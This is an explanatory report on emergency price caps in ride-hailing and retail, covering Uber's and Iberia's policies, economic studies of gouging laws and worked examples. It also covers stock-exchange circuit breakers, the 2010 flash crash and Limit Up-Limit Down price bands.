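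Uber made all rides from around the affected area free and had issued the refunds by the end of the next day. A refund does not help someone who walked because they could not afford a doubled fare.

### From a formula to discretion

In September 2018, almost four years after the promise made in Sydney, Uber published worldwide guidelines that made its Global Security Center responsible for deciding when to cap fares in an emergency. The team, which monitors every area where the company operates, would also refund charges made before staff had recognised the crisis, and passengers could report conditions through the app, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018).

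After a gunman shot passengers on the New York subway in April 2022, Uber disabled surge pricing, capped fares across the city and offered refunds for unintended charges, Fortune (2022) reported. Lyft said it was adjusting fares for some riders who had paid its surge rate when the news first broke.

Uber's current policy is looser than its 2014 policy. When one of the company's four regional security centres determines that a major emergency may have occurred, it "may immediately cap trip pricing in the area". Uber also promises to review unintended charges, work to refund them, and follow local emergency laws where they apply. The policy gives no formula for the cap, so passengers can no longer check a receipt against a published figure, as they could in Boston in February 2015, when the figure was 2.9.

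Discretion lets staff respond to a shooting within minutes, without waiting for a governor to sign a declaration. But a policy under which the company "may" cap fares also allows it to do nothing. In Kyiv, Uber limited fares under an agreement with the government, even though its own policy already allowed it to cap them.

Uber has joined the incident response process of the Transport Management Centre in New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, according to the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*. When public transport fails unexpectedly, Uber is to limit surge pricing until alternative transport is running and demand has fallen. Officials can use a timetable to confirm that alternative transport is running, but Uber has the best figures on demand.

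### Iberia's 99-euro fare

Iberia set a simpler limit after the Adamuz train crash, when it added seats and capped its economy fares at 99 euros. Like India's caps by distance, this limit needed no price history, and passengers could easily check it. It was about 2.7 times the earlier average fare from Málaga to Madrid, which a deputy put at 37 euros, so it was almost as loose as Uber's blizzard cap in New York.

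A fare cap is also less risky for an airline than for a ride-hailing company, because Iberia decides how many flights to run, while Uber's drivers can log off if fares are too low. When demand exceeds the number of seats at 99 euros, the airline sells out sooner and the seats go to whoever books first, but the planes still fly. A firm may be less willing to add flights at a capped fare, since they cost money. Iberia capped fares and added flights at the same time, probably in part to protect its reputation. Because the cap was voluntary, Iberia could also have withdrawn it at any time.

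### What the software needs to know

When someone requests a ride, the software must first check whether the pick-up point is inside the emergency zone. London shows the danger of drawing that zone too small. If fares are capped on one side of a street and free to rise on the other, drivers also have a reason to cross it, leaving the people nearest the danger with fewer cars. A larger zone weakens that incentive, but it also limits fares in districts where nothing has happened.

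The software then needs a start time, which may have to be earlier than the moment staff press the button. For the London attack, a start time of 10:05 would have covered everyone who ordered a car in the 45 minutes before the switch-off. The software cannot change fares already paid, but it can use the earlier time to find trips that qualify for refunds. The company also has to decide which fare applies to a passenger who accepted a price just before the start time and got into the car just after it.

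The software should store a fixed baseline price when the emergency begins. If it keeps recalculating a 60-day average during a long emergency, emergency prices enter the average and raise the cap. Uber's 2014 rule left out the three highest-priced non-emergency days, so the company also needed a calendar of past emergencies in each city to identify those days.

A product list determines which services the cap covers. UberX and Uber Black had different limits in 2016, as one would expect if each has its own price history. If a company capped only the cheaper service, its software could offer more cars at the higher price. The cap also has to cover every part of the price. In Sydney the minimum fare had risen along with the rate per mile, so capping the rate alone would have done little for riders taking short trips.

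The company must then decide what to pay the driver. Under New York's 2015 cap of 2.8 times the normal fare, a passenger would pay at most 56 dollars for a trip that normally cost 20 dollars. Of that, 44.80 would go to the driver and 11.20 to the Red Cross. If Uber had waived its fee instead, as it did after Sandy, the driver would have received all 56. To charge the passenger only 20 dollars and still pay the driver 44.80, Uber would have had to add 24.80 of its own money to every such trip. Estimating how many more drivers each option would bring out requires research on driver supply.

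Finally, the software should log each request's time, place and product, the fare the optimizer would have charged without a cap, the cap, the fare the passenger paid, and the driver's pay. Without the uncapped fare, no one can later tell whether the cap lowered the fare. The log should also include requests that ended without a ride, since a cap may keep fares low while leaving more people unable to get a ride.

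### One trip under three caps

Suppose a ride cost 20 dollars just before an emergency. Over the previous 30 days, its average price was 22 dollars and its highest was 40. If the highest prices from each of the previous 60 days are ranked, the fourth-highest was 36 dollars. California's law, Spain's repealed decree and Uber's 2014 rule would each set a different cap for this ride.

| Rule | Calculation | Cap |
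|---|---|---|
| California | 20 dollars plus 10% | 22 dollars |
| Spain (repealed) | The lower of 40 dollars and 1.5 × 22 dollars | 33 dollars |
| Uber (2014) | The fourth-highest daily peak in 60 days | 36 dollars |

If the optimizer would set a fare of 35 dollars, Uber's cap leaves it unchanged, the Spanish cap lowers it by 2 dollars, and the Californian cap lowers it by 13.

Whether California's rule is the strictest depends on the price history. If the emergency begins on a Saturday night, when the same ride already costs 34 dollars, California's cap rises to 37.40 dollars and becomes the loosest of the three, while the other two don't change. If it begins at four in the morning, when the ride costs 16 dollars, California's cap is 17.60 dollars. A cap based on the price at a single moment can therefore more than double depending on what time an official signs the declaration.

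Uber's cap depends instead on the software's own past peak prices. If the software had charged 60 dollars on four ordinary nights in the past 60 days, the fourth-highest peak would be at least 60, and so would the cap. If those nights also raised the 30-day average to 25 dollars, the Spanish cap would be 37.50, and California's would still be 22. Under Uber's rule, software that surges steeply in normal weeks can therefore charge more in an emergency, even if no one intended this.

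The order changes again for a service whose price is constant. If the ride had cost 20 dollars every day for two months, Uber's rule and the Spanish one would both cap the price at 20 dollars, while California's would cap it at 22.

Kyiv's cap is 1.75 times the base fare and doesn't depend on past prices, so a base fare of 20 dollars gives a cap of 35 dollars. But the company sets the base fare, and raising it by 2 dollars in a quiet month would raise the emergency cap by 3.50 dollars.

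## Do emergency price caps help the people they are meant to protect?

A cap lowers the price for everyone who manages to buy. Whether it helps the people in the emergency also depends on how many of them get a ride, fuel or water at all. That number can change within a day, as soon as more supplies could arrive.

Suppose a storm cuts off power in a small town, and people want ice to keep food and medicine cold. At *p* dollars a bag, 200 − 10*p* people want one bag each. On the first day the roads are closed and the shops have only 100 bags. Without a cap, the price rises to 10 dollars, at which 100 people want a bag. With a cap of 5 dollars, 150 people want one and 50 of them get none.

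If luck decides who gets the ice, each of the 150 people has a two-in-three chance of getting a bag. About 33 people who would have paid 10 dollars or more miss out, and about 33 who would have paid less get a bag instead. Economists measure a buyer's gain as the most the buyer would have paid, minus the price. By that measure, the cap raises buyers' total gain by 250 dollars, from 500 to 750, and reduces sellers' revenue by 500 dollars.

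If the ice goes to whoever queues longest, buyers may gain nothing. When everyone values time equally, the queue grows until each buyer spends about 5 dollars' worth of time waiting. Money and time together then come to 10 dollars a bag again, and nobody receives the extra 5. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, cite studies of the American gasoline shortage of 1973–74 which found that losses from queuing alone could exceed the whole sum that price controls moved from producers to drivers.

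On the second day the roads reopen. At 5 dollars the town still gets 100 bags a day, and each extra dollar in the price brings 15 more from farther away. Without a cap the price settles at 7 dollars and 130 people buy. With the cap, 150 people again compete for 100 bags. Buyers now gain 845 dollars a day without the cap and 750 with it. The cap therefore costs them 95 dollars a day, and three such days cancel what it gained them on the first day.

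Truckers decide whether to set out based on the price they expect when they arrive. If they believe the cap will end when the roads open, a first-day cap doesn't reduce the amount of ice the town gets. If they doubt it, some will stay at home, and the town will get less ice because of a cap that was supposed to end before they arrived.

These sums treat every dollar alike, though a dollar probably matters more to a family with spoiled food than to the owner of a chain of shops. Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, build this difference into a definition. Price gouging occurs in a competitive market, they propose, when a price below the one that balances supply and demand would raise total welfare. Their test comes down to

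*Q*(*s* − *b*) + (*e*/*p*) × *G* < 0

where *Q* is the number of units sold, *s* and *b* are what an extra dollar is worth to the average seller and buyer, and *p* is the uncapped price. *G* is the buyers' total gain from trade, with each dollar of it counted at *b*, and *e* measures how strongly supply and demand respond to price. The first term is the benefit of moving money from sellers to buyers, and the second is the damage from rationing by luck.

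If a seller's dollar counts as 1 and a buyer's as *b*, the left side for the ice market is 100 − 50*b* on the first day, so a lower price helps if a dollar is worth more than twice as much to buyers as to sellers. Once the roads open, the left side is 130 + 32.5*b*, which is positive however much weight buyers get, because buyers as a group now also lose from a lower price. A cap could still help the poorest buyers at the expense of the others.

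### Rides

In ride-hailing, supply may stay fixed only briefly, because a driver at home can be on the road in minutes. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two nights in New York. When a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden ended on 21 March 2015, the number of people opening the Uber app nearby quadrupled. For 75 minutes the surge multiplier moved between 1 and 1.8. The number of active drivers in the area roughly doubled at its peak, the average wait was 2.6 minutes, and the share of requests that ended in a trip did not fall.

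On New Year's Eve, a fault switched off surge pricing across the city from 1:24 to 1:50 am, and the multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1. Waits rose to 8 minutes and 25% of requests went unfulfilled, according to the abstract that Hall and colleagues published on Uber's engineering site. But the full paper says most riders were left without a ride, and Business Insider read its chart as showing that fewer than 20% of requests succeeded. Someone may have confused the fulfilled share with the unfulfilled one, though service got worse on either reading.

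The reason is harder to determine. The fault also wiped out the data on drivers, so the comparison cannot show whether they went home or were all busy, and 26 minutes gave them little time to give up and leave. The three authors, two of whom worked for Uber, acknowledged that drivers might have gone to the concert for the easy pick-ups, with or without surge pricing. Because the fault removed the whole increase at once, it is a better guide to the suspension in London after the 2017 attack than to Kyiv's cap of 1.75.

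Cleaner evidence that drivers respond comes from a different fault, which hid the map of surge prices from some of Uber's drivers in ten cities while others could still see it. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* found that seeing the map explained 10–60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. But the study follows drivers who were already working, so any cars that one district gained came from another.

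A low fare can reduce the number of trips even if no driver goes home. In the Kyiv example in which 62 drivers work whatever the fare, a cap left the number of trips unchanged, but that assumes each driver completes as many trips as before. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) explains why drivers may complete fewer. When too many people request rides at a low fare, the app runs out of idle cars nearby and sends distant ones, so drivers spend more of their time reaching passengers. If a trip takes 15 minutes and reaching the passenger takes 5, a driver can complete three trips an hour. If reaching the passenger takes 15, the driver can complete only two, and 62 drivers complete 124 trips an hour instead of 186. An app could prevent much of this at a capped fare by refusing to send a car more than a few minutes away, though people beyond that range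 would then get no car.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber's records from Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. Castillo estimated how riders and drivers respond to fares and waiting times, then simulated the same market with one fare multiplier for all hours and places. As a share of gross revenue, surge pricing raised riders' gains by 3.57%, lowered drivers' by 0.98% and cut Uber's current profits by 0.50% compared with the uniform price. The rider's gain is about 43 cents on a 12-dollar trip.

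Riders at every income level gained from surge pricing, and the 2020 draft, Castillo (2020), explains why. Surge pricing shortens waits, and riders value the saved minutes more than drivers do. When cars are scarce, it allocates them to people willing to pay more instead of to whoever is nearest. It also lets Uber charge less the rest of the time, because a company with only one price has to set it high enough for the busy hours. Drivers who work long hours lose most, especially women. The draft had estimated the riders' gain at 5.25%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on modelling choices.

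That result is weaker evidence against emergency caps than it is often taken to be. Castillo compared surge pricing with a single price all year round, whereas Kyiv's cap limits fares only on some nights, so most of the benefit of cheaper quiet hours would remain. Data from a few ordinary weeks in Houston also can't show how drivers weigh a higher fare against the danger of a missile attack.

### Fuel, masks and torches

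The evidence from shops and filling stations concerns the effects of storms more than the effects of price caps. *Hurricanes and Gasoline Price Gouging* (Beatty, Lade and Shimshack, 2020) uses daily prices from about 11,600 stations in Florida and Louisiana during the 2004 to 2008 hurricane seasons, when fourteen hurricanes came ashore near at least one station. Retail prices rose by 7 to 9 cents a gallon in the second week or so after landfall, but wholesale prices also rose, and stations' margins were about 3 cents a gallon lower than usual. About 4% of stations raised their margins by more than 20 cents a gallon.

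The number of fuel stations in the landfall area reporting a sale fell by about 40% on the day of landfall and stayed below normal for eight to ten days. After adjusting for traffic, power cuts, weather and disaster declarations, the drop was about 25%. Beatty and colleagues call this consistent with the shortages that theory predicts when prices cannot rise. But they had no direct record of closures, only of whether anyone had used a company fuel card at a station that day. Flooding or evacuation could also leave a station with no card sales. Both states had price-gouging laws throughout, so the study cannot compare storms with and without such laws.

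The laws may not have held prices down. *Price Gouging In A Hurricane* (2019) found that as Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, gasoline prices in Florida and Georgia rose and levelled off well before either state declared an emergency. A cap based on the price just before the declaration would have used the higher price as its baseline.

The most detailed retail study so far is *The Effects and Effectiveness of Emergency Price Controls During Natural Disasters* (Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft that uses weekly sales from more than 60,000 American stores between 2006 and 2019. In the week of a hurricane, severe storm or snowstorm, sales of flashlights rose by 88%, batteries by 37% and bottled water by 24%. The following week, nearly one store in 50 sold no fresh eggs. Average prices hardly moved for most goods, but more than one store in 30 raised the price of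 flashlights by at least 50%.

Stores in states with price-gouging laws were no less likely to make such increases. In the twelve states with a numerical limit, more than half of the stores' flashlight prices exceeded it at some point in the weeks after a disaster. Dinerstein and colleagues searched court records and found no case against a retailer of these goods before 2020. This is partly because shop prices often move by 10–25% in ordinary weeks, such as when a promotion ends, so a price above the limit is weak evidence of gouging. The costs that sellers could cite as a legal defence had barely changed, with wholesale prices flat and trucking costs up by about 6%.

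These findings limit what anyone can conclude from past laws, because a rule that shops ignore neither causes shortages nor protects customers. A hard cap in pricing software would differ from those laws because the software would apply it every time.

To predict what would happen then, Dinerstein and colleagues modeled a shop deciding whether to pay for an extra delivery. In their numerical example, the shop can sell 50 − 3*p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs it 2 dollars. Suppose it has 10 units in stock and a delivery costs 60 dollars. Without a cap, the shop earns most by selling its 10 units at 13.33 dollars each and ordering nothing. With a cap of 6 dollars, it can no longer profit from scarcity, but it could sell 32 units. The 22 extra sales would bring in 88 dollars above the cost of the units, which is more than the delivery costs, so the shop orders. With a cap of 3 dollars,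 the extra sales would bring in only 31 dollars, so the shop doesn't order.

A moderate cap can thus more than triple supply, while a strict one adds nothing. This result depends on the shop having little local competition and on each delivery costing the same regardless of its size. It does not apply to ride-hailing, where each additional driver will work only if the fare is high enough.

A price cap also affects where goods go. In February 1974, when American price controls held gasoline below its market price, the country was about 9% short of fuel. Albrecht and colleagues report that more than 90% of surveyed stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts were out of fuel or limiting purchases, while Idaho and Wyoming had no problem. If every town pays the same capped price, a supplier earns most by first supplying the town that is cheapest to reach, so a one-cent difference in delivery cost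 can decide which town runs out. Albrecht and colleagues estimate the resulting loss at one to nine times the loss from selling less fuel overall. They treat a split between fully supplied markets and markets that get nothing as an extreme case, since contracts and stored fuel slow the process. Regulators probably also caused some of the 1974 pattern by basing deliveries on past consumption.

During the first wave of COVID-19, 34 states already had price-gouging laws that an emergency declaration activated, others introduced rules by executive order, and eight had none. In *Learning to Hoard*, Chakraborti and Roberts (2021) compared how often people in these groups searched Google's shopping pages. Once the laws took effect, searches for hand sanitizer rose about 60% more in states with existing laws than in states with none, or about 80% more when they matched states with similar outbreaks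 and earlier searches. Searches for webcams, which were also in demand but not covered by the laws, showed no such gap. They argue that people in states with older laws had learned to expect shortages and stocked up.

Adding controls for the pandemic and lockdowns cuts the 60% to about 39%. The comparison includes only eight states without a rule, and among states with Republican governors the sanitizer result for existing laws was no longer statistically significant in the main model. Searches also don't measure shortages directly, since someone may search because the local shop is empty or to check whether a price is legal. Chakraborti and Roberts (2024) linked the laws to more social contact in the spring of 2020, which they think may have spread the virus. They base the connection to the virus on their own estimate combined with other studies' findings on contact and infection.

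Hoarding can also happen without a legal price cap. Big retailers delay price rises because they fear accusations of gouging, and the delay encourages customers to buy ahead, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Retailers Inadvertently Contribute to Hoarding* (2020).

### Need and the ability to pay

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends high emergency prices because they can help buyers who would otherwise get nothing. Someone who drives a van of generators into a blacked-out town and charges double helps the buyers more than the many people who stayed at home and sold none, so Zwolinski finds it odd to punish only the seller. In the passages from 2008 that Kominers and Dworczak quote, he adds that a capped price does not separate buyers with urgent needs from those with trivial ones, so the last generator may go to someone who hardly needed it.

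Jeremy Snyder replied in 2009 that some goods are essential to a minimally decent life and that access to them should not depend on wealth. A higher price may make the supply last longer, but it does so by giving the richest people in the community the best chance of getting any.

Both are partly right about the ice market. If a diabetic has only 8 dollars to buy ice for insulin, and a bar owner would pay 15 to chill beer, the bar owner gets the ice at a price of 10 dollars. Under the 5-dollar cap, both have a two-in-three chance of getting it, so the cap doesn't put need first. Snyder's principle supports a rule that identifies need, which a price cap alone does not do.

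The case for a cap also depends on where the goods came from. Zwolinski's van would not be in town without the high price, so forbidding the sale leaves a household without power. A generator that was already in the shop when the storm hit will sell at either price, and the higher price only affects who gets it and how much the owner earns. Max Helveston, a law professor, defends price-gouging laws in *Regulating Economic Opportunism in Postdisaster Markets* (2024). He argues that emergencies give sellers a windfall, and that the laws keep the usual division of gains between sellers and buyers.

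Most people seem to side with Snyder. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm, and 82% called it unfair. People were much more tolerant when a seller's costs had gone up. Kominers and Dworczak report that a survey by Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2023) found the same pattern, but people objected only to increases larger than most state laws allow. According to the Richmond Fed's *Jargon Alert*, support for the laws persists even among consumers who know that caps can cause shortages.

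Economists tend to object that the relevant cost is the cost of replacing the stock. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *Why Gas Stations Should Raise Prices Following Disruptions*, the wholesale price of gasoline rises by 25 cents, and a station makes 27 cents a gallon instead of 2 on the fuel already in its tanks. If the wholesale price had fallen by 25 cents, competition would have forced the station to sell that fuel at a loss of 23 cents a gallon. This symmetry is a fair defence of a business that faces both risks, but a weaker defence of a shop selling generators after a hurricane, because demand for generators seldom falls as suddenly as it rises.

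Such judgments restrain prices even without a law. Between mid-January and March 2020, other sellers on Amazon charged 2.4 times Amazon's 2019 price for 3M masks. Cabral and Xu (2021), in *Seller reputation and price gouging*, estimated that when Amazon ran out, sellers new to the market raised their prices by 178%, while established sellers, who have a reputation to lose, raised theirs by 56.7%. A cap would therefore fall hardest on newcomers, who include both people who bought up the local stock to resell it and people who brought masks from somewhere else.

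Pricing software has this restraint only if its operator builds it in. Public anger harms a business over months, and an optimizer set to maximize today's revenue will not account for that harm.

### Keeping supply without the high price

After Hurricane Sandy, Uber briefly paid drivers double while charging passengers the normal fare. The cost of doing this in Kyiv depends on how many passengers the subsidy is meant to serve. In the invented district where higher pay brings more drivers, 80 people travel at an uncapped fare of 500 hryvnias. Keeping all 80 trips while passengers pay the capped fare of 350 requires a subsidy of 150 per trip, or 12,000 hryvnias in total. But 110 people want to travel at 350, and 110 drivers will come out only if each earns 750. Serving everyone therefore requires a subsidy of 400 per trip, or 44,000 in total. In the district where exactly 62 drivers will work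 whatever they earn, extra pay brings no more cars, though one may still think that people who drive during an air raid deserve it.

Giving money to buyers has a similar limit. If everyone in the ice town gets a 5-dollar voucher on the first day, there are still only 100 bags, so the price of a bag rises from 10 dollars to 15 and the sellers collect the whole subsidy. After the roads open, the same voucher raises the price from 7 dollars to 9, so buyers pay 4 dollars themselves, and 160 people get ice instead of 130. Giving cash to everyone can correct inequality without a cap, but only once more goods can arrive. A voucher for poor households alone would also help them on the first day, by letting them outbid others.

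Rationing, by contrast, is most useful while supply is fixed. According to Albrecht and colleagues, Martin Weitzman (1977) showed that prices do better when people's wants differ widely or their incomes are similar, and that rationing can do better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal. Drinking water fits the case for rationing, while rides across a city better fit the case for prices, since some people could easily wait an hour.

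Kominers and Dworczak favour selling a cheap ration alongside a full-price option, which directs help more precisely than a general price cut. They point out that cutting the price of hand sanitizer from 50 dollars to 40 gives 10 dollars to every buyer who could have paid 50, and nothing to people who cannot afford 40. In the ice town on the first day, the shops could sell 60 of the 100 bags by lottery at 5 dollars and the rest at the market price, which would be about 13.30 dollars. Someone who lost the lottery but needed ice could still buy it at the higher price.

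*Rush of anti-gouging laws fueled COVID surge*, a contributor's article in the Star Tribune, describes a Danish grocer that charged customers more for a second item. An online shop could program the same rule quickly, but it would have to stop customers from opening second accounts to avoid the higher price.

Ride-hailing apps can ration rides by queue. Castillo noted in 2020 that DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, had replaced surge pricing with queues. Waiting in an app is less of a burden than waiting in line at a petrol station, because people can do something else meanwhile. But a person in danger cannot wait, so an emergency queue would need to put some pick-up points or passengers first, such as those nearest an attack or on their way to hospital.

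### Which goods, and for how long

Caps make most sense for essential goods that are already in place and whose supply nobody can increase for a few days, such as water and ice behind a closed road, masks in the first week of an outbreak, or hotel rooms near an evacuated town. Kominers and Dworczak add that caps make most sense when sellers are richer than buyers, the market price is far above cost, and demand is strong among people with little money. They also note that governments often bring in supplies after a large disaster, so the local price matters less. Even then, a cap needs a limit on how much each household can buy. Without one, a family that would have shared one hotel room at a high price may take two at the capped price and leave none for the next family.

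The argument for letting prices rise gets stronger the longer suppliers have to respond. It is strong from the start for repairs, fuel brought from farther away and rides in ordinary bad weather, because supply depends on people choosing to do extra work. It is also strong wherever costs have gone up. In April 2026, when several countries were considering fuel caps during an energy shock, the economist Amihai Glazer warned that sellers would stop selling if the permitted price did not cover their costs (quoted in UC Irvine, *As energy shock continues, will more countries turn to price caps*, 2026). A cap that lasts for months also discourages manufacturers from expanding their factories, which would have mattered more for masks by the summer of 2020 than in March.

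Supplies for a forecast storm are a mixed case because most of the decisions come before landfall. Dinerstein and colleagues found about 4% more truck deliveries than usual to the affected counties in the ten days before a disaster, and about 5% fewer in the ten days after it began. A cap on battery prices during the storm would mostly affect goods that had already arrived. It might still make stores order less next time, but Dinerstein and colleagues assume that stores do not stock up for the chance of a disaster, because they earn so much of their profit in ordinary weeks.

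Nobody has published a good study of rides during attacks, so Uklon's warning about drivers remains untested. The four companies in the Kyiv agreement have records that could help test it, showing how many drivers stayed online and how many requests ended in a trip during red alerts before and after 27 October.

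## How do trading halts interrupt automated trading?

Stock exchanges more often halt trading for a few minutes than cap prices while the market stays open, as Kyiv does with taxi fares. American exchanges wrote their first rules for these halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or about 22%.

Many analysts blamed program trading for the 1987 crash, according to the University of Groningen's *Black Monday*. In program trading, computers send orders for many shares at once when prices meet set conditions. Investment funds used one form of it, portfolio insurance, to limit their losses. The further the market fell, the more their computers sold stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. This can protect a single fund, but when many large funds do it on the same day, each fund's sales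 lower prices and trigger more sales by the others.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1988), which regulates American share trading, told Congress that markets so prone to stress needed "pre-planned circuit breakers", and cited the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move by a set amount. Because the rule is set in advance, nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is bad enough to stop trading.

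Under the first rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. But a trigger set in points takes a smaller percentage fall to reach as the index rises. A 250-point drop from the Dow's close on the day of the crash, 1,738, would have been 14%. The exchanges had raised the first trigger to 350 points by 27 October 1997, when the rule first halted the market, but that was a fall of only 4.5%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Trading resumed after half an hour, and the Dow fell further to the second trigger, 550 points, a total decline of 7%. The next year the exchanges switched to percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%.

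### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the market fell 9%, just short of the first trigger for a trading halt, then rebounded. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report of 30 September 2010, listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

Share prices had been falling since the morning over worries about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next,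 and if 50,000 changed hands, it would try to sell 4,500.

Selling faster as volume rises works when high volume means plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and began reselling them at about 2:41. Their sales raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The E-Mini lost about 3% in four minutes. Other traders, who profit from price gaps between futures and shares, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

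In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 because they were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves. The fund's program registered this as heavy trading. The company finished its sale on 6 May in about 20 minutes, whereas earlier in the year it had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a method that took account of price and time.

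The E-Mini trades on an exchange owned by CME Group, whose software pauses the market if a chain of stop orders would move the price too far at once. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that the software stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 New York time, just after the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The E-Mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

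CME Group (2010) said the pause brought buyers back by letting people enter, change or cancel orders. As an exchange, CME has an interest in saying this, and prices might have recovered anyway. But the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

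The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them ran out of buyers. Trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, hardly any real bids remained. The remaining quotes included stub quotes, which are offers to buy at a cent or sell at an absurdly high price that market makers post only because they must quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

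The joint report's account leaves out Navinder Sarao, a trader working from west London who pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the E-Mini market with large orders that he meant to cancel. American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash, but economists still disagree about how much.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

The exchanges rewrote their rule for market-wide halts in 2012, and it is now based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time stops it for the rest of the day. A 9% fall in the middle of the afternoon, like the one in 2010, would now halt the market.

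Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. If the market recovers after the first and then drops below 5,580 again, trading continues unless the index reaches 5,220.

The exchanges first used these thresholds in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The 7% trigger stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On 16 March it did so one second after the opening bell, before most of the index's shares had gone through their opening auctions. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange each time opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. Automatic messages then stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds.

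Related markets were harder to stop. The options exchanges halted about 900,000 series of contracts, but some 5,000 trades still went through over the four days, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME did not receive the share exchanges' data feed, so its staff listened for the announcement on the call and halted the futures by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and CME let the trades stand. Prices can move a lot in a minute; in May 2010, the E-Mini lost more than 1% in half a second.

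### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide halt does not help when only one stock trades abnormally. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. But a single trade at a bad price could trigger the halt, which began only after that trade had gone through.

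Price bands prevent a security from trading outside a moving price range. American exchanges have used them since April 2013 under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. The plan's text, attached to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), bases the bands on a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when that average has moved by at least 1%, and each new value lasts at least 30 seconds.

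The band extends 5% above and below the reference price for shares that cost more than 3 dollars and are in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies. It extends 10% for most other shares above 3 dollars, and 20% or more for cheaper ones. From 3:35 pm until the close, the plan doubles the width for large companies and for shares at or below 3 dollars.

If a large company's shares have averaged 40 dollars over the past five minutes, for example, their price band runs from 38 to 42 dollars. A pension fund's program starts selling heavily and uses up the bids at 39, 38.50 and 38.20. At 11:00:00 the lowest offer to sell is 38, the bottom of the band, and the highest remaining bid is 37.90. No exchange may execute that bid or display an offer below 38, so the stock enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds.

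If buyers take every share on offer at 38 within that time, or the seller cancels, normal trading continues. The exchanges' data processor calculates a new average, say 39.20, and the band moves to between 37.24 and 41.16. If any of those shares are still on offer at 11:00:15, the exchange that lists the company declares a trading pause. Five minutes later it tries to reopen trading with an auction, which the band does not restrict. If the auction price is 36.80, that becomes the new reference, and the band runs from 34.96 to 38.64.

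The share has ended up well below the original limit of 38 because the band limits how fast a price can move but sets no minimum price. Suppose a large company's share loses 1% a minute for half an hour, with trades spread evenly. It ends 26% lower, but it is never more than about 3.5% below its reference price, so the band never stops the fall. Such drift is a flaw in a fare cap, but here it is deliberate, since the company may really be worth less. The market-wide breaker instead measures the total fall since the previous day, however slowly it happens.

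The plan leaves one situation to human judgement. If the best bid drops below the band while the lowest offer is still inside it, the share is not in a limit state, even though hardly anyone can trade. The listing exchange may then pause trading if it looks abnormal.

### Why a halt ends with an auction

During a pause, traders can submit and change orders but cannot trade. If continuous trading simply resumed, the fastest program would take advantage of old orders that their owners had not yet updated. The first sale might also involve only a hundred shares, so its price would give other traders very little information. An auction instead collects the orders and executes them together at one price, usually the one at which the most shares can trade.

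In the 40-dollar share's auction, the orders might look like this:

| Price (dollars) | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.50 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| 37.00 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 36.80 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 36.50 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The auction settles at 36.80. A buyer who offered 37.50 also pays 36.80, so speed brings no advantage. To guard against an extreme price, the listing exchange sets a range for the auction price, called a collar, and extends the auction if the orders would settle outside it.

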